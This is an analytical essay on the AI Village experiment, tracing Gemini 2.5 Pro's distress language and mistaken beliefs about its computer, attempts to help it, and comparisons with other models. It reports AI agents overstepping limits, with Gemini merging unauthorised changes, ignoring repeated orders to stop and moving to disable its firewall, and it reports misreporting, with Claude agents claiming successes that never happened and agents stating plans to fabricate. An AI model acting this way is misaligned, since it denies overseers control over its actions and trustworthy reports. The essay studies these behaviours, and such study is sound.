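The goal that had produced the poems ended in early November, and the agents had a few days to reflect. Gemini wrote an essay called "Quality over Quantity". During the same period its screen went black, and it twice announced that all its repositories had vanished from GitLab, a website for storing and sharing code. The repositories were still there, and according to AI Digest, Gemini had misread the output of the command that lists them. The profile calls these episodes panics but does not quote the messages.

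Gemini then heard from Nervli, a human artist it lists in its notes as a key collaborator, that its own model might be going away. It wrote a farewell, which the profile describes as serene. When it learned that it would be staying, it wrote a grateful message. The profile quotes Gemini as writing about the experience, "I had written my own ending. I had made peace with my own erasure."

Google had announced the retirement that the profile treats as a false alarm. It gave notice on 2 November that Gemini 2.5 Pro was deprecated, according to Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026). From 1 December, requests to the model through Google's developer service would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. The Village may have had some other way of running the model, or the good news may have been wrong.

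If the Village does use that service, a different model has been answering under Gemini 2.5 Pro's name since 1 December, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes in its prompt. That would be a useful accident. Tekofsky wondered about a fresh copy of Gemini, and this would be the reverse, a new model with the old notes. The latest sessions on the agent's profile are from 21 November, too early to show any change.

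Gemini wrote desperately about a T-shirt shop but calmly about its own retirement, which suggests that its distress language had more to do with blocked tasks than with threats to its existence. A single farewell is weak evidence, though, and Gemini had just spent four months writing stories and poems. With its notes full of finished books, it might well have treated its retirement like the end of another book.

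### The agent census

On 11 November the agents began their census of the world's AI agents, and Gemini moved from fiction to software. In its notes, it blames its own "initial overconfidence" for four merge requests in a row (proposed changes to shared code that someone has to approve) that failed in public. The failures held up the team, and the project's leaders made Gemini work with a reviewer, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini calls the experience a "crucible" that marked "the true beginning of my engineering career".

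Gemini's behaviour had improved less than its notes. As "deployment writer", it was supposed to merge only the exact version of a change that someone had explicitly authorised. According to AI Digest, it merged changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved one after checking three of twelve items. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop. Each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction", and it later announced "GO received" for a publishing command meant for someone else. It also reported that the project's search and filters were "completely broken", then admitted that its testing method was flawed.

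Gemini usually does what it is asked. According to its profile, it agreed to 96% of 450 requests from other agents and followed through on 88%. It seems to find doing nothing much harder. The last five sessions on its profile, all within an hour, are titled "Proactive MR Review" ("MR" means merge request).

This complicates the staff's view that despair pushed Gemini into misalignment. In November it repeatedly overstepped its role, and the messages quoted from those weeks are apologetic and eager. Despair may have made things worse in 2025 and early 2026, but Gemini evidently ignored its instructions without it too.

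## What happened when humans and other agents tried to help

The Village's staff and agents made four attempts to help Gemini 2.5 Pro between July 2025 and June 2026. Each time, Gemini responded quickly but later went back to blaming its computer for its own mistakes.

Nobody left an equally stuck copy of Gemini alone for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the help made a difference. People tend to step in when an agent is at its worst, and a better week often follows a very bad one anyway. The helpers also tended to change several things at once. Tekofsky describes the Village as showing that certain behaviours can happen, without measuring them. Similarly, these attempts show what can happen after someone steps in, but they don't measure the effect of the help.

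### The repair of July 2025

On 10 July 2025, the day after the plea for help, staff member Zak told Gemini that it was clicking on the wrong things. Staff restarted its computer and, according to their blog, AI Village, talked with it "till it felt better". Gemini then went back to work. When AI Digest published Gemini's retrospective, the editors added that it was feeling a lot better.

Tekofsky calls this possibly the first AI mental health intervention, but part of it was ordinary computer repair. Gemini's terminal had probably really failed around then, and a restart may well have fixed it. If so, the restart could explain both why Gemini returned to work and why its mood improved. Zak's diagnosis probably helped least, since Gemini was blaming bugs again within a week.

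Staff later added part of the diagnosis to every Gemini agent's prompt, as standing reminders to look up coordinates and make one tool call at a time. Binksmith says these were meant to prevent mistakes the agents kept making. An agent that clicks and types in the same response gets no screenshot in between, so if the click misses, the text goes into whichever box was already active. That may be how Gemini's subject lines ended up in Gmail's recipient field in 2025.

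Unlike a conversation, the reminders sit in the part of the prompt that the staff write, so Gemini can't shorten them or turn them into a story when it edits its notes. But they didn't solve the problem, and in July 2026 the staff still described Gemini as mostly misclicking. The reminders may have reduced the misclicks, but Binksmith gives no count from before and after.

### The therapy week

From 29 September to 3 October 2025 (Days 181 to 185), the staff set the agents the goal of giving each other therapy for recurring problems. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*, a timeline summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the main account of the week.

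At o3's suggestion, each agent named a recurring problem, a nudge that might help and a strength to rely on. Gemini admitted it diagnosed platform bugs when it should have been looking for workarounds on its own side, and o3 admitted to much the same habit. Grok 4 said it kept retrying workarounds that had already failed.

Less than 90 minutes into the first session, Grok 4 pressed the Enter key more than 20 times with the same result. Claude Opus 4.1 told it to stop and gave it the coordinates of a "Go" button to click. Three minutes later, Grok 4 wrote that this had been "a classic persistence loop" and that it would use the mouse in future. It fell into the same pattern dozens more times that week, even though it had described the problem correctly both before and after the first loop.

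The next day, Gemini had posted the same message about waiting for GPT-5 eleven times in 17 minutes when Opus 4.1 asked, "What simple, immediate action could you take instead of waiting?" Gemini thanked it, agreed that it had been stuck in a loop, and stopped. Gemini's own diagnoses of its loops didn't end them. The question may have worked because it put something new at the end of Gemini's prompt, where Gemini would otherwise have seen mainly its own repeated messages. This kind of help depends on another agent watching.

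The agents had meanwhile put much of their effort into a shared "Mutual-Aid Playbook", which they corrupted by editing it at the same time. Gemini, which usually blamed the platform, called this a coordination problem. On Day 184 Binksmith told the agents to do the therapy in the chat and leave the documents alone. They then came up with a two-action rule: if an agent's action fails twice with identical results, the agent has to try something else.

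This is a good rule for an agent that misattributes its errors, because it works without a correct diagnosis. The agent should stop after two identical failures, whether the button is broken or the agent keeps missing it. But the rule doesn't help when an agent keeps failing in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the Move button, right-click menus and keyboard shortcuts to move a file in Google Drive, and was still trying at the end of the week.

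Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary presents Gemini's silence as the week's greatest success. Gemini posted nothing for more than 100 minutes on Day 184 and for more than 175 minutes on Day 185. The Village ran for 15 hours that week, or about three hours a day, so Gemini was silent for almost the whole session on the last day. The summary calls this silence productive but doesn't mention anything Gemini produced. The silence does show that Gemini could follow a simple request to post less for a day or two, though it relapsed several times by announcing that it was "waiting silently".

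Some of the week's trouble may not have been the agents' fault, and an agent that had learned to blame itself for every problem could have misdiagnosed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which joined the Village that week, spent more than 140 minutes failing to type into one Google document before it found that typing worked normally in a new one.

It's hard to say how long the benefits lasted, because the published accounts don't date most of Gemini's "I will wait" messages. Gemini was blaming the platform again by early December. Grok 4 had little time to improve before the staff retired it later that year.

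### The correction of December 2025

In the week of 8 December 2025, the agents could choose their own goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro began by cataloguing supposed bugs, including "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance", in an "Atlas of Friction". AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reproduces the message that Binksmith posted on 9 December (Day 252). Binksmith told the agents that when their computers behaved oddly, in "the vast majority of cases" they had accidentally made the wrong input. Binksmith added that the staff had watched the agents for many hours and found the two Gemini agents especially prone to misreading their mistakes.

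Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in at once, replying that the failures were probably its own errors and that documenting them was a waste of time. In its notes, it called the correction "The Day 252 Operational Reset" and wrote that this had "fundamentally invalidated" its entire way of working.

The quoted lines from those notes are about the collapse of a framework. A reminder to compare the screenshots before and after a click would have been more useful to the next session. The full notes may have included something like that, but if so, it didn't help much. Gemini spent the next two and a half days on transferring one file.

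Gemini 3 Pro didn't take Binksmith's word and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but the volunteer couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and didn't mention Binksmith. It also wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Gemini 3 Pro claimed credit it hadn't earned, but its account ended with a rule that an agent could use.

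For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correction lasted ten days at most, until it withdrew from the chess tournament over supposed bugs.

Binksmith's message was probably right about most cases, but an agent couldn't use it to work out whether the next unresponsive button was one of the rare real faults. A general statement from the staff also works only if the agents trust the staff. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that at various times agents in the Village believed the staff were gaslighting them, or committing an "industry standard 'blame the user' fallacy". They don't say when, so these beliefs may have had nothing to do with the December message.

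### Fifteen agents and a network test

By June 2026 Gemini believed that an intelligent adversary was blocking its network. On 22 June, Tekofsky asked every other agent to help. Gemini could let them control its computer through a web page that showed its screen. In the message, which AI Digest reproduces on its timeline, Tekofsky told the helpers to "remain true to what you think is logical and real". This was in effect an instruction not to humour Gemini, so their willingness to disagree was not entirely spontaneous.

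Fifteen agents turned up. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be wrong. Gemini responded by looking for a program that would let it take down its firewall, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 strongly advised against it. The others tried various approaches within a few minutes:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the language of therapy.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited 30 seconds to see how Gemini was responding, then told it that the adversary was all in its head.
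- Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game to take its mind off things, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed.
- Opus 4.8 noticed that everyone was ganging up on Gemini and proposed that they wait for an answer.

Gemini answered that it would prove its case with Firestarter, an old firewall program. GPT-5.2 was willing to watch but refused to touch the firewall rules. Gemini then backed down, reasoning that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative". It's hard to know whether concern about evidence or about getting along with the group persuaded it.

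The helpers, led by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, wanted Gemini to run two simple commands before it changed anything. The first, "curl", fetches a web page, and the second simulates a software installation to work out what a program needs. Both worked. GPT-5.4 also checked the network directly and found that the download page for Hyphanet, the network software Gemini wanted to install, loaded normally. Gemini had taken some blocked incoming connections as signs of an attack, but Opus 4.6 pointed out that firewalls routinely block connections on those ports.

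Gemini wrote that the two commands "conclusively" disproved its theory and that it was "formally retracting" its belief in an adversary. The second command, a simulated installation, was slightly weaker evidence than Gemini thought. Such a simulation normally relies on lists of software already stored on the computer, so it would probably have succeeded with the network down. The fetched web page was better evidence, and the real downloads that followed were better still.

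Talk and testing both helped, but observers disagree about which helped more. In *When LLMs give each other therapy*, Carrigan emphasises the talk, arguing that the Claude models got Gemini to state an assumption so that they could examine it together. Carrigan accepts that such talk comes from the training data, but thinks this doesn't explain why it took this form in these circumstances. Sonnet 4.6's summary on the timeline gives more weight to the tests, and suggests that Gemini had avoided testing its theory because doing so felt like defeat.

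The tests seem to have done more to change the belief itself, since Gemini cited them when it gave the belief up. But it ran them only after the others had talked it out of attacking its firewall.

### How long it took and how long it held

*Saving Gemini*, the staff's post about the day, is subtitled "The 9-Min Road to Recovery". In the post, the nine minutes end when Gemini decides that its watch has "been handed to the group". But on the timeline, Tekofsky's message is from 16:00, at 17:04 the agents are telling Gemini that it is not under siege, and the retraction comes after that. The staff seem to have shortened an hour to nine minutes.

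Gemini may have started cooperating after nine minutes and withdrawn its theory only an hour later, since it could hand a watch to the group and still think there was something to watch for. But the agents probably weren't running for most of that hour. Binksmith, describing the Village that month, wrote that the day started at 10am Pacific time. That is 17:00 UTC, and the timeline appears to use UTC. The first agent message that AI Digest quotes from the following day is from 17:01. If Tekofsky posted the message an hour before the agents started, nine minutes of activity would end at about 17:09.

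The rest of the day's events also fit this better. The retraction includes the line "The watch is no longer a solitary one", which is so close to the line in the blog that both were probably written within the same few minutes. By 17:21 the agents had installed Java, downloaded Hyphanet and started its installer. So nine minutes is probably about right. According to the timeline summary, though, the agents gathered "immediately" after Tekofsky's message, and checking the public logs should show which is correct.

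The accounts also differ on how long the change lasted. According to the staff's post, Gemini's notes contained the full correction both at the end of the day and a week later. AI Digest's profile of the agent, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 summarised in November 2026, says that the retraction "didn't hold for long" but gives no example or date.

Both could be right, since the staff checked whether the notes still contained the correction, while the profile covers months of behaviour, in which Gemini often blamed its tools before checking them. Alternatively, Gemini may have returned to the adversary theory in early July, after the staff's check. But no published account quotes it claiming after 22 June that an intelligent adversary was at work. The closest is its short-lived warning about an "unauthorized" serial. The evidence is thin, but Gemini seems to have dropped the adversary theory for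 good while still tending to blame the computer.

Gemini's distress returned sooner than its belief did. On 24 June, two days after the retraction, it spent nearly the whole session posting identical SOS messages about a UTF-8 codec error, which occurs when a program can't decode some data as text, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026). GPT-5.2 passed the messages on to the staff, one of whom eventually came to help.

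The timeline summary describes the computer as frozen and doesn't mention an adversary. It also doesn't include what the staff member found, but misclicks seldom cause this kind of error, so Gemini may have been right this time. If so, asking for help was reasonable, even if Gemini didn't need to keep asking all day. An agent could stop believing a false theory about its computer and still get stuck repeating a complaint, even an accurate one.

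### The trouble with so many helpers

Opus 4.8 said at the start that fifteen helpers were probably too many. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already stepped in to take over Gemini's computer without asking, although Tekofsky's message left it to Gemini to request help. Gemini 3.1 Pro later decided it should calm the situation down first.

The worst confusion came after the retraction, when the agents were installing Hyphanet. Several typed into the same terminal at once, and their keystrokes ran together into commands such as "2kdir", presumably a garbled "mkdir", the command that creates a folder. Other commands failed because the installer prompted for input at the wrong moment. GPT-5.2 apologised for typing by accident, and Opus 4.7 told everyone except one designated agent to stop typing. Hyphanet was running by 17:36, so the collisions probably delayed the installation by only minutes.

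The helpers could have done more harm to Gemini's beliefs. Gemini had just stopped believing in sabotage when it saw its commands change as it typed them, and this time other agents really were interfering. It doesn't seem to have taken this as evidence of an adversary, perhaps because the helpers explained in the chat what was happening.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was a more persistent nuisance. It had made a series of educational games about resisting censorship and offered them about forty times, even after several agents asked it to stop. It also offered to write Gemini "a manifesto about The Unbroken Watch", which would have encouraged the story the others were trying to end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that Sonnet 4.6 also refused to help DeepSeek impose a made-up performance measure on a "recovering" Gemini.

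### Mood, belief and competence

The four attempts had different effects on how agents felt, or at least sounded, on whether they were right about their computers, and on how well they used those computers. The first can improve without the second, and the second without the third.

| Attempt | Mood | Belief | Competence | Return of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Better within a day or so | Repeated the diagnosis without applying it | Could work again, perhaps because of the restart | Blamed bugs again within a week |
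| Therapy week, 2025 | Little evidence | Admitted blaming the platform too readily | Fewer repeated messages, no reported gain at tasks | Cataloguing bugs again by early December |
| December 2025 | Dramatic self-reproach | Withdrew the bug catalogue | Spent two and a half days on one file | Accused the staff after ten days |
| June 2026 | Better, according to staff | Withdrew the adversary theory | No better, according to staff | SOS messages after two days, new bug reports soon after |

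Gemini's changes of belief are less impressive when considered together. It conceded within minutes in the therapy week, and again in December and June, but it had test results only in June. It also agrees to nearly everything other agents ask, so a quick retraction is weak evidence that anything has changed. The June retraction is stronger evidence because it was still in Gemini's notes a week later, and because Gemini started accepting the Village's goals again.

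Gemini's retractions also resembled its old beliefs in style. In June it announced a new approach of "procedural realism" and published a page on Hyphanet called "A New Doctrine", much as it had declared an "Operational Reset" in December. Even if the doctrine is true, a grand account of its past errors takes up space in its notes that could hold practical instructions. Opus 4.8 seems to have seen the risk at the time, as it warned Gemini about falling back into the same reasoning.

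Gemini's mood may have improved simply because its practical problems were solved. In July 2025 it got a working computer and put its T-shirt on sale. In June 2026 the agents who had talked it out of its theory also helped it install Hyphanet, which it had been trying to do, and it then used the network to start a blog called "The Village Green". Both times, someone fixed the problem at about the same time as they reassured Gemini, so nobody can tell how much the reassurance helped.

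None of the attempts made Gemini noticeably better at using a computer. After the June session it went straight back to struggling with the interface, and the staff concluded that it was no better at its goals. Talking couldn't correct its poor aim, so it kept missing buttons, which gave it new reasons to suspect its computer.

Gemini got the most practical help from its publishing partnership with Claude Opus 4.8, which began in July 2026 and which nobody had set up as therapy. Opus sometimes read the chapters off Gemini's screen through the remote connection, so Gemini could finish a story without fixing its computer first.

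## What the logs show about different models

More than thirty models have worked in the Village, and many have struggled with the same kinds of websites, buttons and forms as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their circumstances are similar enough for a rough comparison. Binksmith describes the scaffold as nearly the same for all. The main exception is DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images and so works entirely by typed commands.

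The agents' histories differ much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent its first months working with weak models, and viewers sometimes played tricks on it. A model that joined in July 2026 started out with far more capable models around it and had its own goal.

### Google's models

Gemini 3 Pro joined in November 2025, and observers disagree about its temperament. Tekofsky reports that it "persists through setbacks without expressing distress", unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it explained its setbacks in strange ways. During the chess tournament, it decided that the interface was slow because a tired human was pressing the buttons for it. According to *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, it used the Village's tool for requesting human help to ask someone to make themselves a cup of coffee. It then went back to its games, thinking it had sped up the interface.

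Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Gemini 3 Pro as more suspicious. It called its inbox a "war of attrition" and deleting text a "scorched earth" tactic. It recorded an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT" in response to Binksmith's polite request to stop pasting large blocks of data into the chat. It suspected it was being tested and thought the Village "evolves specific resistances" to its work.

These accounts are compatible if Tekofsky means despair, because an agent can believe it is being persecuted and still carry on working. But text about persecution also counts as distress language, and Gemini 3 Pro produced some.

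A third account, AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the agent as a calm senior engineer who fixed other agents' broken code. It praises the agent for retracting its bug reports as soon as Binksmith corrected it, but leaves out the agent's request for a human to reproduce the bugs and the version in its notes, in which the agent gave itself the credit. The outside observers are more convincing about the agent's mood because they quote the words that the profile omits.

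Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. Its profile records no despair, even though Twitter suspended its account at about 145 followers and staff later told it to stop outreach. It responded by writing a 239-chapter thesis called "Architecture of Friction" in one morning. AI Digest says it tends to grow "a metaphysical vocabulary" around whatever it is doing. In its notes, it described a total of 63 followers on another site as "secured, and held against structural decay".

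All three Google models wrote about routine computer work in grand terms, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro is known for despairing. The dramatic style may well come from how Google trains its models, but the style alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a plea for help.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Claude models more often went wrong by falsely claiming success. In the autumn of 2025, they built a tool to help people see which benefits they qualified for, and the charity Heifer International politely turned it down. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that the refusal was "social proof", because the charity had at least looked at the tool. Tens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof.

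Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in the same period, all truthful, and Tekofsky calls it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". It usually recognized that it was failing, though it was often wrong about why. Opus 4.1, by contrast, reported that it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single tile. An agent that mistakes failure for success has no reason to despair, which may partly explain why the Claudes sound more cheerful.

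That can't be the whole reason, because Claude models do sometimes notice failure. Kozobarich describes Sonnet 4.5 struggling through short, technically broken sessions. It kept promising to make progress, then quit for the day 80 minutes early. Kozobarich mentions no complaints of being trapped or mistreated.

OpenAI's older models tended to drift into record-keeping. o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks while they worked on spreadsheets. o3 also spent much of its time logging bugs, roughly as Gemini did in its bug catalogue, but without Gemini's sense of persecution. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5*, that agent began with two weeks of Minesweeper, which ended when a browser footer blocked its clicks on the bottom row. It then began documenting everything with screenshots and digital fingerprints of files, until Binksmith asked it to cut back. AI Digest's *GPT-5.1* similarly describes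 that agent spending weeks guarding the records for a set of data that never arrived.

The newer OpenAI models have been even drier. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, in 2026 the agent repeatedly reported a "dead button" when its browser tab was simply out of date, and withdrew each report once a refresh fixed the page. Gemini 2.5 Pro became known for this kind of misattribution, but GPT-5.4 checked its explanation and dropped it.

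GPT-5.5 faced setbacks similar to Gemini's in the summer of 2025. It spent four months trying to attract daily players to a puzzle game, and Reddit, Hacker News and the games site itch.io all blocked it. It refused to evade the blocks and documented them. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* quotes the model's assessment that the audience "stayed tiny and fragile". Pauses made up 57% of the model's actions, and pausing is one way for an agent to avoid becoming agitated.

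### False beliefs about intruders

In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 came to believe that someone had hacked or impersonated it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs the episode from the Village's public replays and gives a timestamp for most steps.

Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money, called mana, on the prediction market Manifold, and repayment was due. On 6 August someone broke into its account and sent most of the mana away. That afternoon, Opus 4.5 passed on a user's request that Opus 4.6 send everything it had left to its creditor. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 told two of the people involved about the refusal but forgot to tell a third, aydi.

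Meanwhile, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was warning everyone about a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Its goal at the time was the agents' well-being. The next morning, Opus 4.5 opened its conversation with aydi and found its own message asking for the money to go to the creditor. Opus 4.5 did not remember writing the message, which contradicted the story the agents had agreed on. It concluded that an intruder might have sent it, and GLM-5.2 accepted this as another instance of the pattern it was tracking.

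As with Gemini's adversary, there was one real problem, a gap in the agent's memory and a ready explanation. This is one outside reader's interpretation, but it is easy to check against the timestamps. The tone was different, though, as the messages that floomf2653 quotes read like security alerts and none of them is a plea.

The same model had made the opposite mistake in late 2025. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes Opus 4.5 looking for a comment it had answered on Substack. The page showed one reply, but clicking on it opened an empty form for writing a new one. Opus 4.5 concluded from this confusing page that it had imagined its answer, and called this "a confirmed hallucination". Since it blamed an intruder for its own message in 2026, it had no fixed tendency to blame either itself or others.

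DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious even though it never clicks buttons and so had no trouble with them. In March 2026 the agents built a game together while secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. Tekofsky writes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that DeepSeek "went entirely paranoid". It read the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code as a hidden message spelling a string of Es and Gs, and the Village voted GPT-5 out. But the agents knew from the game's rules to expect sabotage, so the episode is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would explain an ordinary failure.

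### The counts that exist

Nobody seems to have published a count of distress language in the Village. The closest thing is Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers*, an analysis of the chat from September 2025, when 12 agents had run for between 2 and 286 hours each. It used VADER, a word list that rates how positive or negative each word is. Most of the text was neutral. Every agent scored below 6% on negative sentiment, with Grok 4 highest and GPT-4o lowest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely higher than o3 and lower than Claude Opus 4.1.

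On this measure, then, the agent that had published a plea for help two months earlier was unremarkable. There are several reasons not to conclude that its distress was a myth:

- Gemini published the plea on Telegraph, so a count of chat messages would leave it out.
- Word lists miss the point of many sentences. "The build failed" sounds negative to such a list, while "please help me" contains two words that usually count as positive.
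- An average over about five months hides a bad fortnight.
- The analysis came before the bug catalogue and the manifesto.

Tekofsky also plotted Gemini's negative sentiment over time and found a peak around 15 July, which she connects to the end of the merchandise contest and to the plea. But the plea was on 9 July and staff repaired the computer on 10 July, so the peak came several days after the agent had supposedly recovered. The plot may average over a longer period, or Gemini may have been complaining about something else.

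A second word list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, links words to particular emotions. All the agents used positive words most, then words related to anticipation and trust. They used few words related to joy and almost none related to disgust.

In their larger count, which was about deception, the organisers reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries from 2025. They found 64, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did it, such as reporting a fake web address. The count does not directly measure distress, but it shows the value of a systematic search, because in November 2025 Tekofsky had not noticed any such cases after running 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each.

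Agents that write more have more chances to write something desperate, so the table gives activity totals. These run to late November or early December 2026, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose figures stop in early November, and Gemini 3 Pro, which left in March. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* and *GLM-5.3 Flash* cover two of the quieter agents.

| Agent | Joined | Active hours | Chat messages | Messages per hour | Computer actions per hour |
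|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 2,038 | 43,181 | 21.2 | 176 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1,841 | 6,876 | 3.7 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1,586 | 4,862 | 3.1 | 121 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 316 | 2,113 | 6.7 | 119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 1,166 | 3,330 | 2.9 | 169 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1,207 | 6,428 | 5.3 | 139 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1,064 | 3,186 | 3.0 | 145 |
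| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 838 | 467 | 0.6 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 883 | 381 | 0.4 | 123 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | August 2026 | 499 | 916 | 1.8 | 48 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has sent over a hundred times as many messages as Luna. If each wrote something desperate in one message per thousand, Gemini would have written about 43 such messages and Luna probably none. Observers would then describe Gemini as the troubled one, although the two were equally likely to sound desperate in any given message.

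### Reasoning summaries

Reasoning summaries may be written by another model, so they are uncertain evidence of how an agent is doing. In one competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was falling behind and congratulated the leaders in the chat. Its displayed thoughts included "smug bastards," referring to DeepSeek and Sonnet 4.5, and "I'll get them."

Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that another model paraphrased Gemini's thoughts, and they wonder whether Gemini was hiding its resentment or the other model added it. They believe they have seen part of that model's instructions, which told it to write as if the thoughts were its own.

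The second explanation seems more likely, given how suddenly both Gemini agents' thoughts had taken on the "easy peasy" voice. Gemini's original thoughts may still have contained a milder grievance, since a paraphrase has to be based on something. Either way, the line is poor evidence of how Gemini felt about its rivals.

The same problem affects the 64 cases of stated intent. The count would be too high if the summariser exaggerated scheming and too low if it tidied the reasoning. A case is more credible when the agent's action matches its stated plan, and the organisers required that the agent went on to fabricate something.

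### The public dataset

AI Digest released the Village's logs to researchers in June 2026. The release includes about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries, 37,000 computer sessions and 1.14 million computer turns, with screenshots. AI Digest reviews each request for access by hand and updates the data about once a week. A log of changes to the prompts, tools and memory system helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of a new instruction for a change in a model's character.

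No paper using the dataset seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The largest recent study of agent behaviour, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), gathered 345,667 agent runs from 21 benchmarks but discarded all those with more than one agent, so it would not have covered the Village.

Until someone counts the messages, most of what outsiders know about the models' moods comes from stories that people or models chose to tell. Binksmith says that the staff can report only a fraction of what happens and don't notice much of it. Of the 12 posts on the staff's blog, AI Village, between August 2025 and July 2026, two were about the Geminis' troubles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's upset messages are entertaining, so writers look out for them, but they might miss a sad message from GPT-5.1.

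The model-written profiles cover more agents, but they are slanted toward comedy and memorable lines, and Claude models wrote them, including those of other Claudes. So a profile that mentions no distress is only weak evidence that there was none.

Using the dataset can correct for how the stories were selected, but the Village has run nearly every model only once, with one set of notes. The thousands of messages from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, all come from a single run.

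### A count of distress language

A sample script from AI Digest shows that Claude agents have written "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. Counting "trapped" or "desperate" would be just as quick, but the count would include a lot of fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro pasted thousands of chapters into the chat, and some of them presumably describe desperate characters. To get a useful count, readers would have to go through the messages and apply a rule for which ones to include.

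Coders could count a message if the agent describes its own condition or treatment as desperate, trapped, broken or persecuted. They would count "I am completely isolated" or a claim that the environment is hostile to the agent, but not "The Publish button does nothing" or "I will wait", however often the agent repeated it. They would leave out fiction, role-play, quotations and comments about another agent's troubles. They would also need to decide how to treat borderline cases such as Gemini's SOS messages about a codec error, which sounded alarmed but mostly described a fault.

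The best denominator is probably the number of blocked sessions, because an agent that is getting on well has little reason to complain. A session could count as blocked if the agent tried nearly the same action three times in a row and the screen stayed the same. For DeepSeek, the test would be three commands that returned the same error. The numerator would then be the number of those sessions in which the agent wrote at least one message that met the rule:

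*distress rate = blocked sessions with distress language ÷ all blocked sessions*

If one agent is blocked in 400 sessions and sounds distressed in 40 of them, and another is blocked in 40 and sounds distressed in 4, both have a rate of 10%, even though the first sounds distressed in ten times as many sessions. Counting sessions instead of messages also means that an afternoon of identical SOS messages adds only one case per blocked session.

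A language model could first pick out candidate messages. Two people would then code these and a random sample of the rejects, without knowing which agent wrote each message. The sample would show how much the model had missed. The researchers should report chat, notes and reasoning summaries separately. They should count only new sentences in the notes, because agents carry old ones forward between sessions.

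Comparisons between agents should also cover the same weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's posting rate, for example, is 16.4 messages an hour in one AI Digest chart and 1.6 in another, which apparently covers a different period. Comparisons should also count each agent's first two weeks separately, because its notes are nearly empty then and have had little time to affect its behaviour.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of despair messages were close to other models', its reputation would mostly reflect how often it misses buttons and how much it writes. A rate that was high from the first two weeks would suggest that the model itself was the cause, whereas one that rose over the months would suggest that its notes or surroundings were.

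## Distress language in models working alone

Gemini was writing like this in people's coding tools before Gemini 2.5 Pro published its plea. Business Insider's *Google says it's working on a fix for Gemini's self-loathing* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a user on X shared screenshots of a session in which Gemini wrote "I quit" and "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool." Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* adds that Gemini then deleted all the code files it had created. No other agent seems to have taken part. If a model working alone can write this way within an afternoon, months of running alongside other agents aren't needed to produce such language, so cases like this are the baseline for judging what happens in the Village.

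### Gemini in coding tools

The best-known case dates from July 2025, the same month as the plea. A Reddit user had left Gemini working on a compiler in the code editor Cursor, where it kept changing the code and failing the test. Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding* quotes the log. Gemini was "cautiously optimistic" early on. Later it wrote that the next test would work and "I will be free from this torment", and after that it said it expected a complete mental breakdown. It ended by calling itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a redditor it's cautiously optimistic* reports that Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

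On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, and that Google had already shipped updates to address it.

Kilpatrick's explanation accounts for Gemini's repetition better than for what it said. A loop could have repeated a line of code instead, and Gemini was already calling itself a fool before it got stuck on one sentence. The 1% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because most Gemini traffic presumably involves no repeated failure. If one request in a hundred came from a debugging session that kept failing, the bug could affect half of those requests and still affect only 0.5% of all traffic.

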